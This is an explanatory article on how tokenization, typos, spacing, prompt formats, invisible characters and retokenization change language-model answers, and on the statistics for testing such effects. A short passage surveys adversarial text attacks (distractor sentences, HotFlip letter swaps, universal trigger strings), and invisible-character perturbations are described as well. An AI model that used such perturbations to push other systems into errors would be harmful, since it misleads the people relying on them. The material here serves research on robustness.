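# How small changes to tokens and syntax alter what language models write

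## What does a language model receive when someone types a sentence?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. What they write depends on the exact form of the input, including details most people would overlook. In *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi et al., 2026), a model described a fort-building game instead of an icon library when "fort awesome" was written without its space. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025), a model answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" According to the online post *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote what looked like another user's prompt after receiving a message that promised some text "below" but ended before including it.

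These examples were chosen for their large effects, and most small changes do far less. But all small changes reach the model in the same way, which explains why a single space can matter.

### From characters to token numbers

A computer stores text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. A plain English letter takes one byte; many other characters take several. Before the text reaches the neural network, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the bytes into tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few bytes, and each one has a number in the model's vocabulary. Common words usually have their own entry. An example from Columbia University's language processing course, *COMS 4705*, keeps the long word "undoubtedly" whole but splits "beeaaaach" into pieces. The ten models that Tang and colleagues tested have vocabularies of about 32,000 to 262,000 entries.

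Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). Gage published the method in 1994 to compress data, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted it to splitting words. The procedure starts from the smallest units, counts every adjacent pair in a large body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, and then counts again. Each merge adds one entry, so the vocabulary size equals the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges.

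For example, suppose a text contains "the" five times, "this" three times and "hen" once. The pair h+e occurs six times, but t+h is the most common pair, with eight occurrences, so the first merge makes "th". In a recount, th+e is the most common pair, with five occurrences, so the second merge makes "the". If merging stops there, the vocabulary holds t, h, e, i, s, n, "th" and "the", which can be numbered 1 to 8 in that order. To tokenize new text, the program splits it into letters and applies the two merges in the order it learned them.

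| Typed | Letters | After t+h | After th+e | Token numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | t, h, e | th, e | the | 8 |
| then | t, h, e, n | th, e, n | the, n | 8, 6 |
| teh | t, e, h | t, e, h | t, e, h | 1, 3, 2 |

In "teh" the t is followed by e, so neither merge applies. A hurried reader takes "teh" for "the", but the model receives three tokens instead of one, none of which is token 8.

Real tokenizers behave the same way on a larger scale. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokenizer affects a model's behaviour, found that tokenizers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to typing errors. A single typo ("doctro" for "doctor") breaks a familiar token into pieces that rarely appear together in the model's training text. Tokenizers with smaller units split the misspelled word more consistently. Splits can look arbitrary even in text without errors. In GPT-2, an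 OpenAI model from 2019, the number 127 is one token and 677 is two, as *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) shows. This happens because BPE chooses its merges by how often sequences occur in its training text, not directly by what they mean.

Spaces affect which tokens a model receives. Tokenizers commonly split text into chunks before any merging, and *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) points out that this step determines which strings can become tokens. The space often stays attached to the front of the word that follows it. In GPT-2, token 262 is " the" with its leading space, and "the" without one is a different token. Merges do not cross the boundary between chunks. Deleting a space removes that boundary, so the letters on either side can merge into a token that appears in neither original word. Other changes are invisible to the reader. The Cyrillic "а" looks like the Latin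 "a" but takes two bytes instead of one in the usual encoding.

The merges run in a fixed order, so any given text has exactly one result, which researchers call its canonical tokenization. The vocabulary nearly always permits others. In the toy vocabulary, "th" followed by "e" also spells "the", and so do the three single letters. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gives the example of " cat", which could be a single token, a space followed by "cat", or smaller pieces. A string of n characters has n − 1 places where it could be cut, so there are up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to divide it. Retokenization means replacing the canonical sequence with another that decodes to exactly the same text. This requires direct control over the token numbers, because the tokenizer always produces the canonical version of text typed in a chat window.

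### From token numbers to an answer

Token numbers are only labels, so entry 262 is not especially related to entry 263. The model first looks up an embedding for each number, which is a long list of values that it learned in training. Nothing in this lookup records how a token is spelled, but embeddings still pick up some information about spelling from patterns in the training text. *The "spelling miracle"*, an online essay about GPT-3, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small classifier on embeddings alone to tell whether a token contains a particular letter, and it was right about 94% of the time. The experiment did not test for the order of the letters, which a typo like "teh" changes.

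The embeddings then pass through the layers of a Transformer, the network design behind most current models, in which each position can draw on the positions before it. Out of the last layer comes a score for every entry in the vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the scores z into probabilities p that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can adjust. Suppose three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. A temperature of 0.5 raises the first token's probability to about 87%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 51%. According to a Machine Learning Mastery tutorial, the highest-scoring token's probability approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero, provided that no other token ties with it.

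Something still has to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, which Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, describe as the simplest strategy. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. In both cases the program appends the chosen token to the text so far and runs the model again on the longer sequence, until the answer ends. If x stands for the tokens of the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on for those of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

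P(y₁, y₂, y₃, … | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability of each token in the answer depends on the whole prompt, so changing one prompt token can affect every prediction, both directly and through the answer's earlier words. Suppose the two best candidates for the next token score 2.0 and 1.9. A change to the prompt that lowers the first score by 0.2 makes the second candidate the greedy choice, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different word. If the scores were 5.0 and 1.9, the same drop would not change the choice. This is one reason why many small changes have no visible effect while a few produce a very different answer.

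Sampling makes these effects harder to study because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. In *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (2026), an informal test on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, ten identical requests containing only three dashes returned between 17 and 4,867 tokens. A single odd transcript is therefore weak evidence that a missing space had any effect. Experimenters can use greedy decoding, as Tang and colleagues did, or run each version of the prompt enough times to compare how often each answer appears.

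### Base models, chat models and the chat template

The first and longest stage of training teaches a model to continue text. A model with only this training is called a base model. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", since questions often come in lists. A chat model has had further training, including on conversations and instructions, and it answers "Paris". It still predicts one token after another, but the extra training has changed which continuations are probable.

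The chat service places special tokens around each message to mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. This arrangement is called the chat template, and users don't normally see it. The tokenizer for gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights OpenAI has published, adds tokens like these to an older tokenizer and has 201,088 entries. When someone types "hello", the model receives a marker that opens the user's turn, the greeting, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the model's turn. After that last marker, a reply is by far the most likely text to come next.

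A faulty template changes the model's input in a way the user didn't type and can't detect. hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas*, a practitioner's notes, compares the tokens in one set of training data with the tokens a server later sent to the model. In the training data, a newline separated the word "Ok" from the marker that opens a turn (6504, 13, 32001). The server left out the newline (6504, 32001). The two versions would look nearly identical on a screen.

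The markers have learned embeddings, as other tokens do. The network learns in training where one speaker stops and the other starts, and it can get this wrong. Such mistakes are one proposed explanation for the behaviour with unfinished phrases.

### Four kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is a small, specified change to an input, made to see whether the output changes. Sorting perturbations by what they leave unchanged makes clear which results should be surprising.

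| Kind | Example | Unexpected result |
|---|---|---|
| Same text, different tokens | " cat" as one token, or as a space and "cat" | Any consistent change in the answer |
| Same meaning, different text | "doctro" for "doctor" | A change in the substance of the answer |
| Same structure, different meaning | The scrambled question about Paris | The original answer, although the original question is gone |
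| Text without meaning to people | A line of three dashes | A specific, detailed reply, or one that somebody chose in advance |

A model should give the same answer when identical text is split into different tokens, because the two inputs match byte for byte and a person would have no reason to answer them differently. Rewordings and misspellings require judgement because they can change the meaning. "Apart" and "a part", for example, differ by one space but mean nearly opposite things, so a model that treated them alike would be making a mistake. An experimenter who reports that a tiny edit changed the answer has to show that the edit preserved the meaning and that the new answer differs in more than phrasing.

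If a prompt keeps its sentence structure but loses its meaning, the model's answer should change. Shaib and colleagues take it as a possible sign that a model is following the sentence's pattern and neglecting its content if it still answers "France". Text that means nothing to people is the hardest case to judge, because there is no correct answer to compare with. A reasonable reply is that the message seems to be empty. In the test on Austin's Nerdy Things, Claude Opus 5 gave that reply to one dash and to two, but it often wrote whole documents in response to three dashes, which some writing software treats as a dividing line.

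The sorting reflects what people notice. In each case the network just receives a different sequence of numbers, and a missing space can change that sequence more than a rewritten sentence does.

### Accidents, attacks and access

Most typing errors are accidents. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose to make a model err or produce a particular output. The misspelling "doctro" is an accident in a hurried email, but it is an adversarial example if someone picked it from thousands of misspellings because it makes a spam filter fail.

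How people find such inputs depends on their access to the model. White-box access includes the model's weights, which are the values it learned in training, and so allows them to compute gradients. For each number in the input, a gradient gives how much the probability of a chosen output would change if that number changed slightly. With black-box access, people can only send inputs and read the outputs. Security researchers often define these categories by how much an attacker knows. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*, which summarises work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, contrasts attackers who know the system fully with those who have limited access, and slides by the institute's Vassilev add a "gray-box" category. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss has white-box access to it. Claude Opus 5 runs on servers that its users cannot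 inspect, so outsiders have only black-box access.

Adversarial text is older than chat models. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to the passages in a reading test, and question-answering systems became much less accurate even though the correct answers stayed the same. In 2018 Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues presented HotFlip, a method that used a classifier's gradients to choose which letters to swap. A year later Eric Wallace and colleagues found short strings of tokens that pushed a model towards a chosen output across many different inputs.

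## How much do typos, spacing and formatting change the answer?

Ordinary users of language models misspell words, paste in text with stray spaces and lay out their examples in whatever way seems tidy. Published estimates of how much these habits matter range from less than one percentage point to more than 80. Some of that variation reflects real differences in the effect, some comes from how the researchers scored the answers, and some is chance.

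### Searching through prompt formats

Until 2023, papers that tested language models rarely described the layout of their prompts, because most researchers assumed it made little difference. Sclar, Choi and colleagues tested that assumption in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), using few-shot prompts, which show the model a few solved examples before the question. They define a format as the fixed text around the content, so "Passage: … Answer: …" and "PASSAGE … ANSWER …" are two formats for the same task.

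Their tool, FormatSpread, starts with a hand-written grammar. Each field in a prompt has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. Fields are joined by a spacing string, such as a newline or two vertical bars. The tool can change the separator, the spacing, the capitalization of the descriptor and the numbering of any listed options (A, B, C or I, II, III). It keeps the descriptor's wording fixed, so all the formats should mean the same thing to a reader. Other rules exclude layouts that nobody would naturally type.

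The tool then estimates the spread, which is the accuracy in the best format minus the accuracy in the worst:

spread = maxᵢ accuracy(pᵢ) − minᵢ accuracy(pᵢ)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the formats.

Testing every format on every question would take too much computation, so FormatSpread uses a method called Thompson sampling to choose which formats to test. It keeps a probability distribution over each format's likely accuracy. In each round, it draws a random value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's distribution. Formats that do badly in their first few batches are rarely tested again, which leaves more evaluations for the close contenders. FormatSpread uses half its evaluations to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. In a trial with 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, its estimate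 came within one point of the true spread between them, compared with four points when the evaluations were divided equally among the formats.

Sclar and colleagues applied the tool to Llama 2 models, Falcon models and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With only ten randomly chosen formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. A search over 320 formats gave GPT-3.5 a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2. Llama 2 70B had a median of 17.1 and a maximum of 87.6, but the two models aren't directly comparable because the researchers had to score them differently. The effect persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning (further training on following instructions).

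A single formatting edit sometimes changed accuracy by ten percentage points or more. In one task, the model sorted short passages into four types of stereotype. Its accuracy was 4.3% when the prompt used "passage:" and "answer:" as descriptors, and 82.6% when spaces replaced the two colons. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time, so the colons pushed the model towards wrong labels with some consistency. In another task, changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%.

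Most single edits changed accuracy by less than five points. About 11% changed it by five points or more when the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave the permitted answers, and 24% did when they required the output to begin with the expected answer.

They also found no sign that some formats are inherently better. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another. When the researchers made two edits in a row, accuracy rose twice or fell twice in about a third of cases, which is what a random order would produce. So a prompt writer can't expect to find a good format through a series of small improvements. The format can also change which model scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format about 14% of the time.

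### One character between the examples

Newer models have the same weakness. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates one solved example from the next. They tried 30 punctuation marks and other symbols on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to mathematics. The gap between the best and worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. The researchers estimate that gaps of this size equal about three years of progress on the benchmark. Depending on the separator, any of the three models could rank first.

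A larger model scored higher but was no more consistent. On a test of commonsense questions, accuracy varied by 40 points for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and by 29.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter version.

GPT-4o had the widest gap on MMLU, scoring 78.6% with "@" as the separator and 33.0% with "?". The low score for the question mark accounts for much of the spread across separators. The average over all 30 was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Without the question mark, the average rises to about 70.6% and the standard deviation falls below six points. MMLU questions have four options, so 33% is also close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o may have failed to identify which question to answer, or replied in a form that the scoring program didn't accept. Su and colleagues are cautious about commercial models, because the companies can process a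 prompt in undisclosed ways before the model receives it.

Few people would separate their examples with question marks. Most would use a newline, which was one of the two best separators overall for the open models. But "#" and "&" also produced large drops, and both are common in real documents.

### Misspelled, shuffled and invisible characters

In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) damaged the words rather than changing the format. They altered GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems, in three ways.

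The misspelled words in this study are much worse than ordinary typos. Each has four errors: a letter deleted, a letter replaced by a similar-looking or nearby one, two adjacent letters swapped and a random character inserted. "World" might become "w0adl". In the shuffled versions, each word's letters are in random order. In the third kind of damage, the researchers inserted invisible Unicode characters called variation selectors after every visible character. For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of problems each solved. "Thinking" means the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

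| Model | Clean text | 30% of words misspelled | All words misspelled | All words shuffled | One invisible character after each visible one | Three invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 | 90.4 | 88.5 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 69.0 | 11.9 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6 | 61.6 | 2.7 | 38.4 | 57.5 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 48.2 | 1.1 | 40.7 | 43.4 | 2.6 |
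| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 62.5 | 6.9 | 35.8 | 10.0 | 1.1 |

DeepSeek-Reasoner's score fell by only four points when the letters within words were shuffled, even though most people would struggle to read a problem that begins like "A bero tskea 2 tsolb of uelb frebi". Shuffling keeps every letter of a word, while the four-error misspellings remove some letters and add false ones, and no model did well when every word had four errors. However, GSM8K has been public since 2021, so a model trained on these problems might recognise one from a few surviving words and numbers.

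A single kind of error did far less harm than all four together. When the errors were all deletions, all swaps, all replacements or all insertions, accuracy fell by no more than 40%, even with every word affected. Deletions hurt most and insertions least. Someone who mistypes one word in twenty makes far fewer errors than a test that alters every word.

Reasoning before answering usually helped, but Qwen3-235B, a larger relative of the model in the table, solved 71.6% of the fully shuffled problems without reasoning and only 58.0% with it. Within the Qwen3 family, larger size helped more reliably than reasoning did. None of these is a 2026 frontier model, so the percentages are a better guide to which kinds of damage are difficult than to how well the newest models handle them.

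The harm done by inserted characters depends partly on how the tokenizer splits the text. When Zhuo and colleagues replaced the invisible characters with a visible "A", one "A" per character cut Qwen3-30B's accuracy to 3.2%. Two per character did less damage, because the tokenizer had often merged a single "A" with the letter beside it into one token, which hid the original letter from the model. Once the researchers forced every character into its own token, more noise did more harm. Varying the invisible characters also lowered accuracy, from 67.1% when the same one was always used to 2.2% when the researchers drew from all 256 variation selectors.

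Models sometimes recover the meaning of an altered problem by writing out a clean version before solving it. When an invisible character was inserted after each visible one, Qwen3-30B did this in 67.3% of its responses. It solved 49.6% of the problems that it rewrote and 33% of those that it didn't. When the rewritten problem was accurate, the final answer was right 93% of the time, but when it contained mistakes, the answer was right 28% of the time, slightly less often than with no rewriting. Accurate rewriting may be a sign that the model had already understood the problem, so the comparison is only weak evidence that rewriting helps.

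With the letters shuffled in 30% of the words, Qwen3-30B solved 76.0% of the problems when told to rewrite them first, 71.6% with no instruction and 68.8% when told not to rewrite them. Writing out the clean text therefore helps a little, but most of the recovery happens without it. Zhuo and colleagues call this part implicit. They point out that the model doesn't strip out the noise letter by letter. After reading "t", "h" and "e" with invisible characters in between, it writes "the" as a single token, so it must have recovered the word inside the network before it produced any text. For shuffled words, they hypothesize that the model's position encoding keeps neighbouring letters close together, so that it can treat them as a set.

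### Patient messages and film lists

Changes in advice are harder to score than answers to maths problems, which have one correct answer, but they may matter more. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) studied patient messages using 61 cases from a cancer dataset and 147 health questions from Reddit, after removing cases in which the patient's sex was medically relevant. Four models gave advice on each case: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model named Palmyra-Med. The researchers compared the models' advice on whether patients should manage the problem themselves, whether they should see a clinician and whether they needed a resource such as a lab test.

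They ran each case at least three times per version and counted how often the recommendation shifted. The table shows four of the nine changes they tried, averaged over the models and both datasets.

| Change to the message | Self-management (%) | Clinic visit (%) | Resource (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra whitespace | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
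| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

Changing the tone had larger effects than adding typos or whitespace, but the typo and whitespace results are easier to interpret because simple search-and-replace rules made those changes. Llama-3-8B rewrote the messages to change their tone, and a rewritten message may also suggest something different about the patient's condition.

Extra whitespace also made the models recommend less care more often, by 3.6 points for self-management and 4.0 points for visits. Typos raised the rate by 1.9 points for visits and had no clear effect on self-management. With whitespace added, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. A shift of several points matters more in a hospital, which might process thousands of messages, than on a benchmark. The patients who type badly also aren't a random sample. Gourabathina and colleagues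 chose typos and stray spaces partly to imitate people with limited English or little computer experience. Gourabathina told MIT News that these models are often trained on medical exam questions and then used for quite different work.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares the treatment decisions of clinicians and models when the patient's gender or the style or format of the case changes. The models recommended self-management less often than the clinicians did and ordered more resources, such as lab tests. When a language model had summarised the case, the clinicians' decisions shifted but the models' didn't. A summary can leave out or play down clinical details, so changing the decision may have been the better response.

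*PARSE* (Lacalamita, 2026), a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, tested requests that have no single correct answer. Lacalamita asked GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-7B to recommend films and to rate how appropriate it is to share certain information in education, then repeated the requests with grammatical changes, typos and non-standard dialects. Grammatical changes had minimal effect. Typos and dialect shifted the film recommendations towards generic, higher-rated titles and made the privacy judgements more restrictive.

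These shifts went in the same direction in all three models. Random variation from typos would cancel out over many requests, but with a consistent shift, people who write in a certain way would keep getting blander recommendations.

### The same prompt, ten times

Sampling can change a model's answer even when the prompt stays the same. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by asking ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from published business research was true or false. They sent each prompt ten times, first to GPT-3.5 in 2024 and then to GPT-5 mini in 2025.

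Cicek and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini gave the same answer all ten times for 86.8% of the hypotheses. It was right every time for 72.9% and wrong every time for 13.9%. For the remaining 13.2%, it answered "true" at least once and "false" at least once. GPT-3.5 was consistent on 80.2%. Cicek and colleagues stress that GPT-5 mini gave at least one wrong answer for more than a quarter of the hypotheses, but it got about half of those wrong every time. These consistent errors are a problem of accuracy, and repeating the question wouldn't reveal them.

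GPT-5 mini's overall accuracy was between 79% and 81% on nine of the ten repetitions and 78% on the other. Some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and these changes mostly balanced out. Anyone comparing two prompts on a test of this size should expect their scores to differ by a few points even if the prompts are identical.

Answers to the same prompt can also vary over longer periods. *Jagged competencies*, a study of academic research tasks, gave ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral the same prompts over fifteen weeks and found that some were considerably more consistent than others. Companies can update a hosted model during an experiment of that length, so researchers need to run the original and altered prompts at the same time.

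Some variation often remains even at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding and should remove it. A common reason is that computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1.00 + 0.004 to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

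Real chips keep more digits, but a model adds up an enormous number of terms for each token. Servers also process requests from several users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. A different order changes the scores slightly, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. A typo can have the same effect, so some answers that seem to depend on a typo could also have changed because of how busy the server was.

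### When the scoring is to blame

Even a stable model can look unstable if the scoring program is too rigid. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the prompt sensitivity reported in published studies. A program that looks for the letter "B" may reject "the second option", although both are the same answer. If a change in the prompt leads the model to write a sentence instead of "B", its score drops even though it knows just as much.

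They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve templates for each. The templates varied the wording of the instructions, the labels of the options and the way of asking for a response. For each response, they compared a conventional automatic score with the verdict of a second language model, which was given the question and the correct answer and judged whether the response matched.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Using the language model judge reduced the standard deviation to half a point. It also made the ranking of the four open models more consistent across templates. The average correlation between rankings, where 1 means the same order every time, rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A second judge from another company gave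 nearly the same results.

Good scoring is possible without a language model. On a benchmark of harder maths problems, Hua and colleagues scored answers with a conventional program that recognises equivalent expressions, and they measured about as little sensitivity as with the language-model judge. This suggests that the problem is poor answer matching.

In the paper's own check, human readers marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates, and the results complicate its conclusion. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every one. For the other 27%, the template affected whether the answer was correct. That share rose to 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The paper treats the 73% as evidence of robustness. It probably is for someone ranking models, because gains and losses cancel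 out in the average, but it is less reassuring for someone who asks a question only once.

Sclar and colleagues found more than twice as many large effects when they required an exact match at the start of the output, so part of what they measured was probably a change in answer style. Their other method, comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers, is also unreliable according to Hua and colleagues. The scoring method may have affected the separator results too. Having a judge rescore GPT-4o's answers with "?" as the separator would show how much of the drop to 33% came from wrong answers.

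The critique doesn't extend easily to damaged words. Its templates were fluent paraphrases without typos, and rigid matching can hardly explain why a model that solves 94% of clean maths problems solves 1% when every word has four errors. How the output will be used also matters. If a company's software accepts only the letter "B", a model that writes "the second option" has failed at the task, even if a judge would mark the answer correct.

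### Testing whether a difference is more than chance

Suppose a researcher asks a model 200 questions, then asks them again with typos added. The model's score falls from 180 correct (90%) to 172 (86%). These totals don't show how the answers to individual questions changed.

| | Right after typos | Wrong after typos |
|---|---|---|
| Right before typos | 166 | 14 |
| Wrong before typos | 6 | 14 |

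The model lost 14 correct answers and gained 6. The other 180 questions came out the same way both times, so they carry no information about whether typos help or hurt. McNemar's test looks only at the 20 that changed. If typos had no tendency either way, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The exact version of the test asks how often 20 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6:

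p = 2 × [C(20,14) + C(20,15) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 2 × 60,460 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.12

C(20,14) is the number of ways to choose 14 items out of 20, and the factor of 2 allows for an uneven split in either direction. A split like this would occur by chance about one time in eight. The usual standard requires p to be below 0.05, so the researcher can't conclude that typos lowered accuracy.

The typos may still have done harm, because 200 questions may be too few to detect it. With ten times as many questions and the same proportions, the model would lose 140 answers and gain 60, and p would be far below 0.001. The p-value also depends on how many answers changed. If the model had lost eight answers and gained none, the drop would still be four points, but p would be about 0.008. Readers can't run this test when a paper reports only the two accuracies. Sclar and colleagues used McNemar's test to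 compare models. In 76% of the cases in which the two larger Llama 2 models switched rank, both the original lead and the reversed lead were statistically significant.

A spread compares the best of several results with the worst, so chance alone can produce one. Even if no format were better than any other and formatting only changed which questions the model got right, ten formats tested on 1,000 questions would show an average spread of up to about five points. The median spread of 7.5 points in the 2023 study is only modestly above that, but the spreads of 50 points or more are far larger than chance could produce. Testing more formats also widens the spread. Sclar and colleagues expected it to grow by at least five points on about 17% of tasks when the number of formats rose from 10 to 20.

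McNemar's test requires answers that can be marked right or wrong. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a method that also works for free text. The researcher collects k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the altered one, then measures how similar pairs of answers are. One set of similarities, P₀, comes from pairs of answers to the original prompt and shows how much the model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. The other set, P₁, comes from pairs with one answer from each prompt. A number T measures how far apart the two sets are.

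To test whether T is unusually large, the researcher pools all 2k answers, splits them at random into two groups of k and recalculates T. Repeating this many times shows how T varies when the labels "original" and "altered" are assigned at random. The p-value is the share of random splits in which T is at least as large as the observed value. With three answers per prompt, only 20 splits are possible, so p can't be lower than 1/20, or 0.05. With five answers per prompt, there are 252 possible splits and the minimum is about 0.004.

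Rauba and colleagues used the test to see whether models respond to changes that should matter and ignore those that shouldn't. Most of the models they tried did poorly. With false alarms allowed for 5% of the irrelevant changes, the test detected 23% of the relevant changes from Mistral-7B's answers and 4% from GPT-3.5's, the latter being about what chance would give. With enough samples, the test can give a low p-value for a slight change in phrasing that no reader would mind, so the size of T matters as well.

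In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) show that standard statistical tests can mistake differences in wording for differences between products, and that more data makes this mistake worse. They study simulated market surveys, in which a language model plays many different shoppers and says whether each would buy a product. Because the answers depend on wording, a careful researcher presents each product in several paraphrases. To check the tests, Helm and Priebe split 50 paraphrases of a message about buying sneakers into two halves and treated the halves as different products. Because both halves described the same product, a sound test should report a difference only about 5% of the time. The sign test and the Wilcoxon test, two common choices for paired data, reported one in more than 80% of trials in some set-ups.

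Both tests treat the simulated shoppers' answers as independent. But the shoppers all read the same paraphrases, and a phrase that makes one of them more likely to say yes tends to do the same to the others. Fifty shoppers reacting to the same phrase therefore provide little more evidence about the product than one would. Helm and Priebe average over the shoppers first, which leaves one difference between the products for each pair of paraphrases. Their test then randomly flips the signs of these differences many times and checks how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the real one. In simulations, and with ten Mistral and Qwen models, this kept the false alarm rate close to or below the intended rate.

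The number of paraphrases limits what the test can detect. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs, and at least two of those always produce an average of the same size as the real one, so an exact version of the test can't give a p-value below 2/32, or about 0.06. Getting under 0.05 takes at least six pairs. For the same number of requests, Helm and Priebe found that 20 paraphrases with 5 repetitions each detected real differences more often than 5 paraphrases with 20 repetitions each, for nearly every model. Studies of typos face the same choice, because running one misspelled prompt a thousand times measures the effect of that misspelling precisely but gives very little information about any other.

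## What happens when the same text is cut into different tokens?

Retokenization splits the same text into different tokens, so if a model's answer changes, different wording can't be the cause. For this reason, Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, call it "unusually clean" among perturbations. In their example, the word "probable" can be one token or two.

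| Segmentation | Tokens | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | probable | 1 |
| Alternative | prob, able | 2 |
| Character by character | p, r, o, b, a, b, l, e | 8 |

Models train almost entirely on canonical sequences and rarely on the other two, which are also usually longer. A drop in performance could therefore come from the extra length as well as from the unfamiliar tokens.

### How much performance remains

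*Broken Tokens?* tested three instruction-tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 20 benchmarks, including science questions and maths problems. One version of each prompt split the canonical tokens at random into smaller tokens from the same vocabulary, with every split the vocabulary allows equally likely. A second version gave each character its own token. The table shows how much of its original performance each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

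| Model | Random segmentation (%) | One token per character (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

On ARC-Challenge, Qwen-2.5 answered 86.4% of the questions correctly with canonical tokenization and 84.6% with random tokenization, while OLMo-2 fell from 77.0% to 39.6%. Such percentages make a weak model look better than it is, because a model that understood nothing and guessed on a four-option test would still score about 25%, roughly a third of OLMo-2's 77.0%.

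The researchers also varied how finely they cut the text. Performance generally fell as the number of tokens grew.

### Where a different segmentation helps

Splitting text into smaller tokens can also give a model information that its usual tokens obscure. The same researchers built four tasks in which spelling or the position of digits matters, and Llama-3.1-8B did better on all of them with non-canonical tokens. Using one token per character raised its accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters, from 49.7% to 57.4% at finding words to fit an acronym, and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code.

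Accuracy rose most on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers, from 36.5% to 70.2%. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. The researchers grouped them from the right instead, as 8, 492, 079 and 913, which is how people place commas. This removes an ambiguity, because when the groups start from the left, the value of each group depends on the length of the number. Here "849" stands for 8,490 million, but with one digit fewer it would stand for 849 million.

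These tasks were chosen to favour the alternative tokens, and the same model did worse on most of the general benchmarks. Still, the results show that the canonical sequence isn't always best for a task. Splitting can also fix some glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that a model handles wrongly.

Jain and colleagues looked for helpful segmentations by trying many at random. They gave an OLMo-2 model 151 segmentations of each problem in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming tasks. They used greedy decoding, so any variation in the programs came from the tokens in the prompt. The model solved more problems overall with ordinary sampling from the canonical prompt, but trying different segmentations solved some that ordinary sampling missed. A few of those successes may be luck, given the number of attempts.

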